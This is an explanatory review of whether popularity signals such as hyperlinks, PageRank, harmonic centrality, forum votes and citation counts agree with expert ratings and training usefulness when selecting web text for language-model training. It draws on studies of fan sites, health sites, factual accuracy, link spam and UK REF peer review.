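# Popularity, links and citations as signals of quality in AI training data

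## The signals, three meanings of quality, and how to read a correlation

Developers of large language models train them mostly on text from the web, and they discard most of what they collect. Suppose a developer has a crawl, a bulk copy of a few billion web pages, and can keep one page in ten. The developer could rank the pages by how many other pages link to them, or by how many votes they received on a forum such as Reddit. The developer could also run a small model over the text of each page and keep the pages that most resemble examples someone has chosen as good. Links and votes are popularity signals, counts of what people did with an item that the developer uses as a stand-in for its quality. Stars on a code repository and citations of a scientific paper are also popularity signals. These counts already exist and take little work to use, since nobody has to read the items. It is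 much less obvious that they pick the pages an expert would pick, or the pages that make a better model.

Pretraining data is the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict words. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that fetches web pages and publishes the copies. Ostendorff (2026) notes in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that the pipelines that turn these copies into training sets discard most pages as low quality. The pipelines use hand-written rules, such as limits on document length, and quality classifiers, which are small models that score each document by its text. Popularity affects the data before this filtering, because Common Crawl cannot fetch the whole web and decides what to fetch next mainly by a score computed from links. A page that a classifier would have rated highly may therefore never reach the classifier.

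Preference data is used later in training, once the model can already write. It consists of pairs of texts, often two answers to the same question, with a label saying which is better. Developers train a reward model on these pairs and use its scores to steer the language model's further training. They can pay annotators for the labels, or get them free from a forum if they are willing to assume that the reply with more upvotes is better. Here the signal is used to put two texts in the right order, whereas in pretraining the crawl filter uses it to find the best tenth of a very large pile.

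### Three meanings of quality

In this literature, "quality" can mean popularity, expert judgement or usefulness for training. Popularity is measured by counting, and expert judgement is a rating by people who know the subject, including peer reviewers. Training usefulness is how much a model's test results improve when an item, or a set of items, is in its training data. It depends on the tests and the rest of the training data as well as on the item itself. For example, a second copy of an excellent page probably improves the model very little, even though it is as good as the first.

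Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, contrasts expert evaluation, which is based on the thing itself and is deep, slow and expensive, with collective evaluation, or popularity, which is based on external information and is superficial, fast and cheap. Papers on training data usually use "quality" in a different sense. Ostendorff, for example, uses the word for a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be in pretraining, and warns that this prediction is only a proxy for test results. A high classifier score is therefore not yet evidence that a page is useful for training, let alone that it has merit.

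Each pair of meanings needs its own evidence. To compare popularity with expert judgement, researchers ask experts to rate items and compare the ratings with popularity counts. To compare either one with training usefulness, they have to train models on different selections of data and test them. Even if popularity correlates at 0.5 with expert judgement, and expert judgement at 0.5 with training usefulness, the correlation between popularity and training usefulness can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

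### In-degree, PageRank and harmonic centrality

A link centrality is a score for a page computed only from its position in the network of links. The simplest is in-degree, the number of links that point to the page. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, compare it to a majority vote in which every link is a ballot, and note that it is easy to spam. Anyone can create a thousand pages that link to the page they want to promote.

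PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page devised for the Google search engine, gives more weight to links from pages that themselves rank highly. For a page x in a collection of N pages,

PR(x) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(y₁)/L(y₁) + … + PR(yₙ)/L(yₙ)]

where y₁ to yₙ are the pages that link to x, and L(y) is the number of links on page y. The constant d is the damping factor, usually 0.85. One can picture a reader who clicks at random, following a link on the current page with probability d and otherwise jumping to any page in the collection. PR(x) is the share of visits that x receives in the long run. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, printed the first term as 1 − d, without the division by N. Their scores therefore add up to the number of pages and not, as they wrote, to one.

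Three pages are enough to see it work. Let A link to B and C, let B link only to C, and let C link only to A. With d = 0.85 the first term is 0.05, and

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

Putting the second equation into the third gives PR(C) = 0.0925 + 0.786 × PR(A). Putting that into the first gives PR(A) = 0.1286 + 0.668 × PR(A), so PR(A) is 0.388. PR(B) is then 0.215 and PR(C) is 0.397. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A. B's link comes from A, which divides its weight between two pages. For a real web graph, a computer starts with equal scores and applies the equations repeatedly until the scores settle. Franceschet estimates that this takes 43 rounds for three digits of accuracy.

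Harmonic centrality, the score that guides Common Crawl, uses distances instead:

H(x) = the sum of 1/dist(y, x) over all other pages y

where dist(y, x) is the smallest number of clicks that leads from y to x. A page one click away adds 1, a page two clicks away adds 1/2, and a page from which no path leads to x adds nothing. That last rule is the reason for the formula. An older measure, closeness, takes one over the sum of the distances, and it breaks down when some distances are infinite, as many are on the web. Boldi and Vigna drew up a short list of properties that any sensible centrality should have, and of the classic measures they examined only harmonic centrality had them all.

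| Page | In-degree | PageRank | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.388 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.215 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.397 | 2 |

Harmonic centrality ties A with B because it does not depend on how many other links the linking page has. On the real web, in-degree and PageRank are more closely related than this small example suggests. Fortunato and Boguñá, in *How to make the top ten*, derived that the average PageRank of pages with a given in-degree should rise in a straight line with in-degree, provided that heavily linked pages are not especially likely to link to one another. Four large samples of the web fit this prediction well. Individual pages scatter around the line, most widely where in-degree is small. A finding about in-degree therefore applies to PageRank fairly well for heavily linked pages but rather poorly for pages with few links.

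### PageRank's descent from citation analysis

The idea behind PageRank is older than the web. In the 1970s the standard way to rank scientific journals was Eugene Garfield's impact factor, the citations a journal receives divided by the number of papers it published in some earlier period. Pinski and Narin (1976), in *Citation Influence for Journal Aggregates of Scientific Publications*, objected that it counts a citation from a peripheral journal as heavily as one from a prestigious journal. They also objected that it favours journals of long review articles, and that it ignores the habits of fields: biochemists give many references and astronomers few, so a citation may not be worth the same in both. Their remedy was an influence weight W for each journal i,

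W(i) = [W(1) × C(1,i) + … + W(n) × C(n,i)] / S(i)

where C(k,i) is the number of references from journal k to journal i, and S(i) is the number of references that journal i gives out. Multiply W(i) by S(i) and call the result T(i), the journal's total influence. The equation then says that T(i) is the sum of T(k) × C(k,i)/S(k) over all journals k, so that each journal hands on its own influence in proportion to its references. This is PageRank with the damping factor set to one, an equivalence that *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) spells out.

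Even then, the choice of denominator changed which journal ranked first. Among four physics journals, the same citations gave *Physical Review Letters* the highest influence weight, *Reviews of Modern Physics* the highest influence per article, and *Physical Review* by far the highest total influence.

Brin and Page presented their method as an extension of academic citation counting to the web, with links in place of citations. Bensman (2013), in *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank*, goes further and argues that PageRank is Garfield's theory of citation indexing with Narin's weighting added. Franceschet traces the circular definition to 1949, when the sociologist John Seeley applied it to children's lists of the other children they liked. Seeley wanted a better index of popularity, and the mathematics provides one, but a high score does not guarantee merit.

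Because of this ancestry, the long record of comparisons between citations and peer review is relevant to web data. Hyperlinks and citations both point to other documents, and the same arithmetic turns them into rankings. But the analogy is loose in one important respect, because an author normally has some reason to cite a particular paper, whereas a template can put the same link on ten thousand pages.

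Brin and Page wrote that PageRank "corresponds well with people's subjective idea of importance". Thelwall (2003), in *Can Google's PageRank be used to find the most important academic Web pages?*, tested a similar claim by computing PageRank for pages on the sites of 156 universities in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. University home pages ranked highly, but so did legal notices. The top page at the University of Wolverhampton was a disclaimer that every official page had to link to, and the top page in New Zealand was a copyright notice. The top result in Britain was a mistyped address, which was the only link on each page of a large set of course descriptions. Plain in-degree, the number of links to a page, gave no better results. Most of these links ran between pages of the same site, and Common Crawl avoids much of this problem by scoring hosts, a host being one web address such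 as en.wikipedia.org with all the pages under it. Still, the results show that a page can rank first on a link measure without anyone having admired it.

### What a correlation is worth

Studies that compare a signal with a judgement mostly report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. The usual one is Spearman's rho. For n items without ties, rho = 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. If links rank five pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an expert ranks the same pages 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, then S is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ranks suit popularity counts because a page with a million links would otherwise dominate the calculation.

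When the judgement is yes or no, studies tend to report ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of good items above a cut-off score against the share of bad items above it, as the cut-off is lowered. The area equals the chance that a random good item outscores a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, calculates that a random young American man is taller than a random young woman 92% of the time, so using height to predict sex gives an AUC of 0.92.

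Correlations are harder to feel. For preference data the natural translation is the chance that the signal picks the better of two random items. Assume that signal and quality are jointly normal, which means bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them and the same scatter all along the line, and let r be their correlation. Draw two items. The difference between their signals and the difference between their qualities also have correlation r, and the signal picks correctly whenever the two differences have the same sign. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the chance that both are negative as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). The chance that both are positive is the same, so the signal is right with probability

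1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Dunlap (1994) proposed this conversion in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* as a way to explain correlations to people without training in statistics. Here r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but under the same assumption it differs from Spearman's rho by at most 0.02, so either can be used.

For the crawl filter, the average quality of what the developer keeps is the useful figure. If an item's signal is x standard deviations above the mean, its expected quality is r times x standard deviations above the mean. The top tenth of a normal variable averages 1.755 standard deviations above its mean, so the top tenth of items by signal averages about 1.75 times r standard deviations above the mean in quality.

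| r | Chance of choosing the better of two | ROC-AUC, better half against worse half | Average quality of the top tenth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.57 | 69% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The AUC column is calculated under the same assumption, using the formula 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2). Its values are higher than the pairwise figures because AUC leaves out pairs from the same half, which are often close calls. A study that reports an AUC of 0.64 and one that reports 60% of pairs correct may have found the same correlation.

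A signal with r = 0.3 ranks four pairs in ten in the wrong order. Over many pairs, these errors partly cancel if they are random, but not if they all lean the same way. The same signal looks better as a filter. About 29 in 100 of the pages it keeps are below the crawl's average, compared with 50 in a random draw, and about 22 in 100 belong to the true best tenth, compared with 10 in a random draw. Correlations between citations and peer review vary considerably by field, and noise in the reviewers' scores lowers the measured correlations.

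All these figures assume that quality rises linearly with the signal, even in the tails, which may not be true of links. A correlation summarises the whole range of pages, but a developer who keeps only the top tenth needs to know how good those pages are. If quality rises with in-degree among obscure pages and then levels off among famous ones, r can still be 0.3 overall while the average quality of the top tenth falls well short of 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. Spam and legal notices make this worse because they are concentrated among the most-linked pages, which the filter keeps. Very strict cut-offs are a problem even if the signal and quality are jointly normal. Meyer shows that jointly normal variables have no tail dependence, meaning that the overlap between their extremes shrinks towards nothing as the cut-off rises. At r = 0.3, only about 6% of the pages in the top 1%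 by signal are also in the top 1% by quality. That is several times better than chance, but it still leaves out nearly all of the best pages.

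## Links and traffic compared with expert ratings of websites

Researchers can test whether well-linked sites are good sites by asking people who know the subject to rate a set of sites without seeing the link counts, then comparing the ranking by ratings with the ranking by links. Amento, Terveen and Hill (2000) ran an early test of this kind in *Does “authority” Mean Quality?*, and Amento, Terveen and colleagues (2003) gave the full account in *Experiments in Social Data Mining*.

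### Fan sites on five topics

All five topics came from popular entertainment: the television series *The Simpsons*, *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and *Babylon 5*, and the musical acts the Smashing Pumpkins and Tori Amos. The researchers collected the 824 sites that Yahoo's hand-made web directory listed under these topics. Forty students each picked the 15 best sites on one topic. Then 16 self-described experts from the researchers' own organisation, three or four to a topic, rated about 200 of the sites from 1 to 7. These were all the sites that at least two students had picked, plus a sample of the rest. The rating form showed only web addresses, so the experts had to visit the sites. Pairs of experts agreed fairly well, with correlations averaging 0.71 and ranging from 0.58 for Tori Amos to 0.87 for *Babylon 5*.

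The researchers counted a site as good if most of its raters gave it 5 or more, and 32% of the rated sites met that standard. They then ranked the sites by each of several measures and looked at the top of each list.

| Measure | Good sites in the top five | Good sites in the top ten | Average expert rating of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 76% | 60% | 4.69 |
| PageRank | 72% | 58% | 4.51 |
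| Number of pages on the site | 72% | 63% | 4.72 |
| Number of images on the site | 64% | 63% | 4.64 |
| Similarity of the text to the topic | 44% | 53% | 4.13 |
| Size of the front page | 32% | 30% | 3.64 |

(The top-ten percentages leave out the Smashing Pumpkins, who had only seven good sites.)

PageRank had no advantage over counting links (in-degree). Across the five topics, 19 of the 25 sites that in-degree ranked in the top five were good, compared with 18 for PageRank. The two measures ranked the sites in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The number of pages on a site did about as well as either, even though it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of the site. Amento and colleagues suspect that it reflects how much work the owner has put in. The first four measures in the table did not differ significantly from one another.

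If signal and quality are jointly normal, the top-five figure for in-degree corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, and the top-ten figure to just under 0.5. That is a good result for a signal so easy to compute, but the conditions favored it. The crawler did not go beyond the sites on Yahoo's list, so every link it counted came from another site on the same topic, which made in-degree close to a vote by fans of that topic. Half of the students had worked with an interface that displayed link counts, and the students' choices determined most of what the experts rated, so poorly linked sites were probably scarce in the sample. The researchers expect the measures to do better on a more varied collection.

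### Companies, universities and tennis players

Upstill, Craswell and Hawking (2003), in *Predicting Fame and Fortune*, used links from the whole web to test whether companies that do well on published lists also have well-linked home pages. Nobody rated the sites themselves. For the home pages of 5,370 companies traded on American stock exchanges, they read PageRank, on a scale from 0 to 10, from Google's browser toolbar and obtained link counts from a rival search engine.

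Companies in the Fortune 500, a ranking by revenue, had on average about one point more PageRank than the others, as did companies on *Fortune*'s list of the most admired, which is based on peer review. Companies on *Business Week*'s list of the 100 most valuable brands had about two points more. In-degree, the number of incoming links, showed the same differences. Its logarithm correlated at 0.77 with the PageRank shown in Google's toolbar, so Upstill and colleagues saw no reason to prefer PageRank, which takes more computation.

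The larger gap for brands suggests that links follow fame more closely than merit. People can link only to sites they have heard of. Links also follow the interests of the people who make web pages. Technology companies had a PageRank one point higher than other companies, and average PageRank by industry ranged from 6.66 for internet services to 4.08 for savings and loans. Savings banks were probably not that much worse at their business or at making websites. At the time, a Google search for "jakarta" ranked a Java programming project above the capital of Indonesia.

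In *Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings*, Nelson, Klein and Magudamudi (2008) matched the entries in eight published rankings of real-world things to web addresses. They then compared each ranking with the order in which Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Live Search placed the addresses without any search words. They used one ranking, of films, twice with different addresses, for a total of nine experiments. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of 57 comparisons between a published ranking and a search engine, only five gave a tau that was both statistically significant and above 0.40 in absolute value. One of the five was negative, with Google tending to reverse the order of *Money* magazine's ten best places to live.

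The 0.40 threshold is rather strict, because tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. Yahoo's order had a tau of 0.34 with the Academic Ranking of World Universities over the full list of 50, and Google's had a tau of 0.31 with the *US News* ranking of business schools. If the underlying quantities are jointly normal, both correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.5. But these were the best cases. Google's order for the 50 universities had no relation to the published ranking, and the average tau for the 18 comparisons that used the longest lists was only 0.05.

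This evidence about links is inconclusive for several reasons. The search engines combine links with other information, and their rankings did not agree well with one another. Several of the rankings used for comparison are not expert judgements. *Fortune* ranks companies by revenue, *Billboard* ranks songs by sales and airplay, and the tennis associations rank players by results. A player's site may attract links for other reasons, such as the player's charm or ability to speak English. For 24 of the 50 men on the tennis list, the researchers found no suitable home page and used Wikipedia instead.

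The lists also contain only the very best of their kind, which makes agreement harder to find. If links and quality correlated at 0.5 across all universities, they would correlate at only about 0.18 among the top 1% by quality, because the differences in quality within that group are small compared with everything else that affects links. Links could therefore help separate strong universities from weak ones but still fail to rank the fifty strongest.

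For universities, too, how well links indicate quality depends on what is being ranked. Mike Thelwall's 2001 paper *Extracting macroscopic information from web links* found that British universities with more incoming links per member of academic staff tended to have higher official research ratings. But when Thelwall ranked individual pages, copied software manuals and legal notices came near the top. At the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology, seven of the ten most-linked pages belonged to one copy of the manual for the programming language PHP, apparently kept for a single course. Every page of the manual linked to those seven. A clickable map of British universities, probably the most widely used resource on any of the British sites, had 891 links from other universities but was missing from the national top 100 by either measure used. Counting only links from other sites gave much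 better, though still imperfect, lists.

### Health sites scored against clinical evidence

Health is the best field for this kind of test because raters can check a site against trial results. Griffiths and Christensen (2005), in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, took 24 depression sites from a web directory, three for each toolbar PageRank from 0 to 7. Two specialists scored each site by how many of 20 statements from clinical guidelines it got right, such as that antidepressants are not addictive or that people should not stop taking them suddenly. The two specialists' scores correlated at 0.94, so they contained very little noise. The average site scored 3.6 out of 20.

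PageRank correlated with these scores at 0.59, about as well as ratings by three people with a history of depression (0.62), who used DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging health information. Health professionals' ratings with the same questionnaire correlated at 0.80.

In a second test, Griffiths, Tang and colleagues (2005), in *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, sampled 30 more sites, six from each of five bands of PageRank, and had two raters apply the same 20 statements. The correlation was lower this time, at 0.23, and not significant. It rose to 0.61 when sites with a PageRank of zero were excluded. There is a case for excluding them, because a zero on the toolbar could mean that a page had few links, but also that Google had not indexed the page or had penalised it. But a developer who filters the web by links still has to decide how to treat the lowest-ranked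 pages. The samples are also small enough that the two results are compatible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.59, and from about −0.14 to 0.55 for 0.23.

Both studies sampled equal numbers of sites with low, middle and high PageRank. This is a sensible way to test whether a relation exists, but PageRank likely varies more in these samples than among depression sites in general. Wider variation raises the correlation, so it would probably be lower in a random sample.

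Griffiths and colleagues also built an alternative to PageRank that used only the text of a site. They compared 110 good pages about depression with about 3,000 other pages, picked out the words and phrases that distinguished the good ones, and scored each new site by how strongly it featured them. They combined this with a similar score for relevance to depression. The combined score correlated with the specialists' scores at 0.85, and adding PageRank did not improve the prediction. The comparison is a little unfair to links, because the researchers made the word list long enough to include the name of every treatment with evidence behind it, and the specialists gave sites credit for covering those treatments. Still, the result fairly represents what a text-based classifier can do when someone has defined good content precisely and supplied examples.

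Sondhi, Vydiswaran and Zhai (2012), in *Reliability Prediction of Webpages in the Medical Domain*, found a smaller advantage for text. They collected 180 reliable pages from sites accredited by the Health on the Net Foundation, which checks, for example, whether a site names its authors and cites its references. They then searched Google for the same medical topics and chose 180 pages that clearly failed such criteria. A classifier that used the words on the page sorted 80.6% of pages correctly, against 72.5% for one that used the PageRank of the site and of the sites it linked to. Simply trusting any page on a site with a PageRank above 4 was right 78.5% of the time, but moving that cut-off one point in either direction lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

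Nearly all the pages with a PageRank of 6 or more were reliable, while those at 5 or below were a mixture. PageRank therefore did best when the researchers counted accepting an unreliable page as three times as bad as rejecting a reliable one. On that measure, rejecting everything would score 75%, the word classifier scored 85.0%, and the PageRank classifier scored 89.7%, the best of all the combinations they tried. A strict PageRank threshold kept out unreliable medical pages but also excluded many reliable ones. The reliable pages all came from accredited sites, which are probably better established than most, and this may have helped PageRank.

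Site ownership may explain part of the relation between links and quality in health. In the 24-site study, Griffiths and Christensen found that sites run by organisations averaged 6.1 out of 20, while those run by individuals averaged 1.5. *Can Consumers Trust Web-Based Information About Celiac Disease?* (2012) reports that non-profit sites, including those of governments and patient groups, had significantly higher PageRank than commercial ones. If links mainly distinguish institutions from private individuals and shops, they will help less in choosing between two institutions.

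Traffic has been tested less than links, and the little evidence is discouraging. *Quality of consumer-oriented websites containing information about the second trimester ultrasound examination* (2020) compared DISCERN scores with ranks from Alexa, a service that estimated how many visitors sites had. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.23 in size, and none was significant. Position in Google's results did slightly better, in that pages nearer the top were somewhat more reliable (a correlation of 0.28), but position was not significantly related to the overall score.

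### Factual accuracy

A well-made site can still get its facts wrong. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), researchers at Google tried to measure accuracy directly. Their software extracted 2.8 billion simple statements from more than two billion web pages, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "place of birth" and a country. A statistical model then estimated both which statements were true and whether apparent mistakes came from the site or from the software. A site's score was the estimated share of its statements that were correct, and 5.6 million sites had enough statements to receive one.

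The researchers plotted this score against PageRank for 2,000 random sites and described the two as "almost orthogonal", meaning practically unrelated. They then drew 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9, checked ten statements from each by hand, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Forums also tended to score badly for accuracy; for example, one answer on Yahoo's question site placed the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones in New Zealand.

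The gossip sites are more convincing evidence than the accurate sites with low PageRank. Low PageRank among 65 of the 85 accurate sites means little, because most sites have low PageRank. In the plot, the accuracy scores are estimates with errors, and more than half of all sites scored above 0.8, both of which push the correlation towards zero. The score also covers only facts that fit the pattern of subject, property and value, so it can't be used to judge an essay or a proof. Even so, the comparison is fairly strong evidence that a large audience does not make a site accurate.

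### Why the results differ

The correlation can be around 0.6 for fan sites and some depression sites but near zero for factual accuracy because the studies measured different things. The depression score counts how many of 20 correct statements a site contains, so a short page that makes only two statements, both true, scores 2. Larger sites have more chances to score and also attract links. In the fan-site study, the experts looked for sites that gave a good overview of the topic, and the number of pages predicted their ratings as well as links did. *Knowledge-Based Trust* measures the share of a site's statements that are true, which does not rise just because the site is bigger. Links may well be a better guide to the amount of effort and material in a site than to its accuracy.

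How well links match expert ratings also depends on whether the pages were already on topic. Yahoo's editors had sorted the fan sites by topic before anyone counted links, and web directories had done the same for the depression sites. Within such a collection, a link usually comes from somebody interested in the subject. Similarity to the topic predicted the experts' ratings poorly because all the pages were already on topic. Amento and colleagues give the example of a student's paper and a book of criticism on Shakespeare's sonnets, which are equally relevant but not equally good. Counting links across the whole web means comparing pages on unrelated subjects, such as a gossip site and a page on carpal tunnel surgery, and the gossip site has the larger audience. A crawl is much more like the whole web than like one of these collections.

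Every measure in the fan-site study worked better for whole sites than for single pages. Upstill and colleagues crawled 100 pages from each of 20 company sites and found that the home page almost always had the highest PageRank. Apple's home page, for example, had a PageRank of 10, and its page about a particular laptop had 7. This doesn't mean the laptop page is worse, because people usually link to the home page. Scoring whole hosts avoids this problem and most of the trouble with navigation bars, but it gives every page on a host the same score, whether the page is excellent or careless.

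A signal can be good at removing the worst sites but poor at ranking the rest. Links failed to rank the fifty best companies or films, but a high PageRank did separate accredited medical pages from dubious ones. The pattern of links can also reveal signs of spam, the extreme case of a bad site, that the number of links does not.

### Link spam

Link spam is the creation of links in order to raise a page's score. It works on in-degree, which is just a count of the links to a page, and also on PageRank, because every page has a little PageRank to pass on even if nobody links to it. Suppose a spammer makes 1,000 pages, each with a single link to a page the spammer wants to promote, and no other site links to any of these pages. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the promoted page ends up with about 128 times the PageRank of an average page. If it links back to the 1,000 pages and to nothing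 else, PageRank circulates among them and the figure rises to about 460.

Upstill and colleagues checked whether this happened in practice. They found 280 nearly empty pages that linked to a company selling higher search positions, and compared them with company home pages. If PageRank resisted spam, these pages should have had a low PageRank for their number of links, but their PageRank was high for that number. Spam pages with a PageRank of 6 had a median of 44 incoming links, whereas ordinary companies with the same PageRank had 1,168. Google may already have removed the clumsier spam from its index, so these may be the pages it missed. Even so, the researchers concluded that Google must also be relying on blacklists and other methods.

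Link structure becomes much more useful once somebody has marked a few sites as honest. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen devised in 2004. People choose a set of trustworthy seed pages, and trust spreads from these along links, so that pages close to the seeds receive more of it. The calculation is nearly the same as PageRank's, except that when the imaginary reader stops following links, they jump to a seed page instead of a random one. Unless a seed links, directly or through other pages, to the spammer's 1,000 pages or the page they promote, all of them have exactly zero trust, however many more pages the spammer makes.

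Link structure is better suited to rejecting spam than to ranking good sites, because spammers control the links that leave their own pages but have much less control over links from honest pages, which they have to buy, plant in comment sections, or add by breaking into a site. Honest people link to both good and mediocre encyclopaedias, so links don't separate those in the same way. The method also gives a trust of zero to an excellent page that no trusted site links to, and links alone cannot distinguish that page from spam.

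Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, took the idea further by training models to learn which patterns of links go with credibility. They built monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, each with 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links, and added text from the sites. One task was to predict expert ratings of 11,520 news domains. These ratings range from 0 to 1 and combine the scores of six sources, including professional fact-checkers. A model that used links, text and changes over time had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.162 for existing methods. The researchers report that each of the three contributed, so links seem to carry some information about credibility that the text lacks. But such a model can learn from which sites link to a domain as well as how many do, so its success is not evidence that in-degree or PageRank would rate news sites well.

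The second task was to sort 662,575 domains into credible and not credible, and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. This result is mainly about detecting fraud, because about 98% of the labelled domains came from collections of legitimate sites and phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Fewer than 5,000 domains had labels for misinformation.

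## Citation counts compared with peer review, field by field

Most of the website studies had only dozens or hundreds of expert ratings. Academic papers have tens of thousands, because the United Kingdom regularly pays academics to read and grade its universities' research. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the provisional grades of individual articles from the 2021 round with their citation counts. The funding bodies shared the grades with the project and required their deletion the same year.

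### How a REF panel scores an article

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) guides the allocation of about £2 billion of research funding a year. In 2021, just over 1,000 experts on its 34 subject panels graded 185,594 outputs, most of them journal articles. The panel chair assigned each output to two experts, who scored it independently on a nine-point scale and then agreed on a score. The whole panel discussed the results, groups of panels met to align their standards, and the organisers checked the distribution of scores across the exercise. The final grade runs from one star ("recognised nationally") to four stars ("world-leading") and covers originality, significance and rigour together.

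The procedure is thorough, but the experts probably read quickly, because each had about 370 outputs to score in about a year. Many of these outputs were outside the expert's own speciality. For instance, the panel that covered library and information science had no specialist in citation analysis.

In 11 of the panels, experts who disagreed could also look at citation data. These panels included medicine, biology, chemistry and physics, the fields where citations correlate best with the grades. Some of that correlation may therefore exist because experts had seen the citations.

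### Comparing citations across fields and years

Raw citation counts mostly reflect a paper's age and the habits of its field. Thelwall and colleagues therefore used a field-normalised citation score. For a paper with c citations,

score = ln(1 + c) / average of ln(1 + c) over all papers in the same field and year

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 1 means that the paper has an average number of citations for its field and year. Suppose that one field cites heavily and another lightly, and that each published five papers in a given year.

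| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily citing field: citations | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Score | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 2.33 |
| Lightly citing field: citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 2.60 |

The paper with 6 citations in the second field scores higher than the paper with 100 in the first. The logarithm limits how much one highly cited paper can raise its field's average. Without it, the average in the first field would be 23.4 citations, and the paper with 10 would score far below average, although it is the second most cited of the five.

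The score's accuracy depends on how journals are classified by field. Scopus, the database that supplied the citations, lists the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* under both physics and miscellaneous arts and humanities. The journal's well-cited articles on sound waves therefore raise the average used to score humanities articles.

### Agreement by field

The comparison covered 87,739 articles published from 2014 to 2018, with citations counted in January 2021. Citations and grades correlated positively in all 34 panels, but the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other ways of sorting articles into fields to check how much the results depended on the REF's division into subjects.

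| | REF panels | Dimensions | Scopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Chemistry | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Lowest correlation | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

(The Scopus figures leave out its multidisciplinary category.)

Citation counts agreed most closely with peer review in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine and least in the arts and humanities, with engineering and the social sciences mostly in between. This pattern held under all three schemes for grouping work into fields, but the exact figure for a field, such as chemistry, varied more between schemes. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that the REF panels are better at grouping similar work together, while the other schemes mix in topics where citations are less closely related to quality.

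If citation counts and review scores were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.57 would mean that the more cited of two chemistry articles is also the one reviewers rated higher about 69% of the time. The figure would be 61% in mathematics and barely above 50% in the weakest panel. The small positive correlations in the humanities may be partly due to social science articles that were placed in humanities categories. The correlations for classics (70 articles) and theology (124 articles) are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

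In nearly every field, the average grade rose almost linearly with the citation score, though in some it flattened slightly at the top. Because the score uses logarithms, each doubling of citations corresponds to roughly the same gain in average grade. Going from 100 citations to 110 therefore corresponds to a much smaller gain than going from 5 to 15.

### The most cited articles

A developer who sets a very high citation threshold can't count on getting only excellent papers. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 articles with the highest citation scores in each panel, and in no panel did all 25 have four stars, the highest grade. That alone is weak evidence, because even if nine in ten highly cited articles deserved four stars, all 25 would have them only 7% of the time. In seven panels, nearly all of the 25 did have four stars. But in most panels, an article from this top group was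 more likely than not to have a lower grade.

Allowing three to five years for citations instead of two did not change the result. Some very high counts belong to notorious papers, such as the one that wrongly linked the MMR vaccine to autism, but these are too rare to explain a pattern in every field. It is normal for a merely good article to become extremely well cited.

### The 2014 exercise and journal averages

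*The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review of whether metrics could replace or support the panels, had earlier compared REF 2014 grades with citations for articles published in 2008 (about 25,000, according to Thelwall and colleagues). Across all subjects combined, grades correlated at only 0.2 with raw citation counts and 0.3 with field-weighted counts. Within single panels, the correlation with raw counts was 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology, but below 0.3 in most of the social sciences, arts and humanities. A few were negative, though one correlation was based on just 15 articles.

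Part of the gap between 0.2 overall and 0.6 or 0.7 within a science arises because using raw counts across all subjects means comparing biochemists with historians. Links also worked better among sites on one topic than across the whole web.

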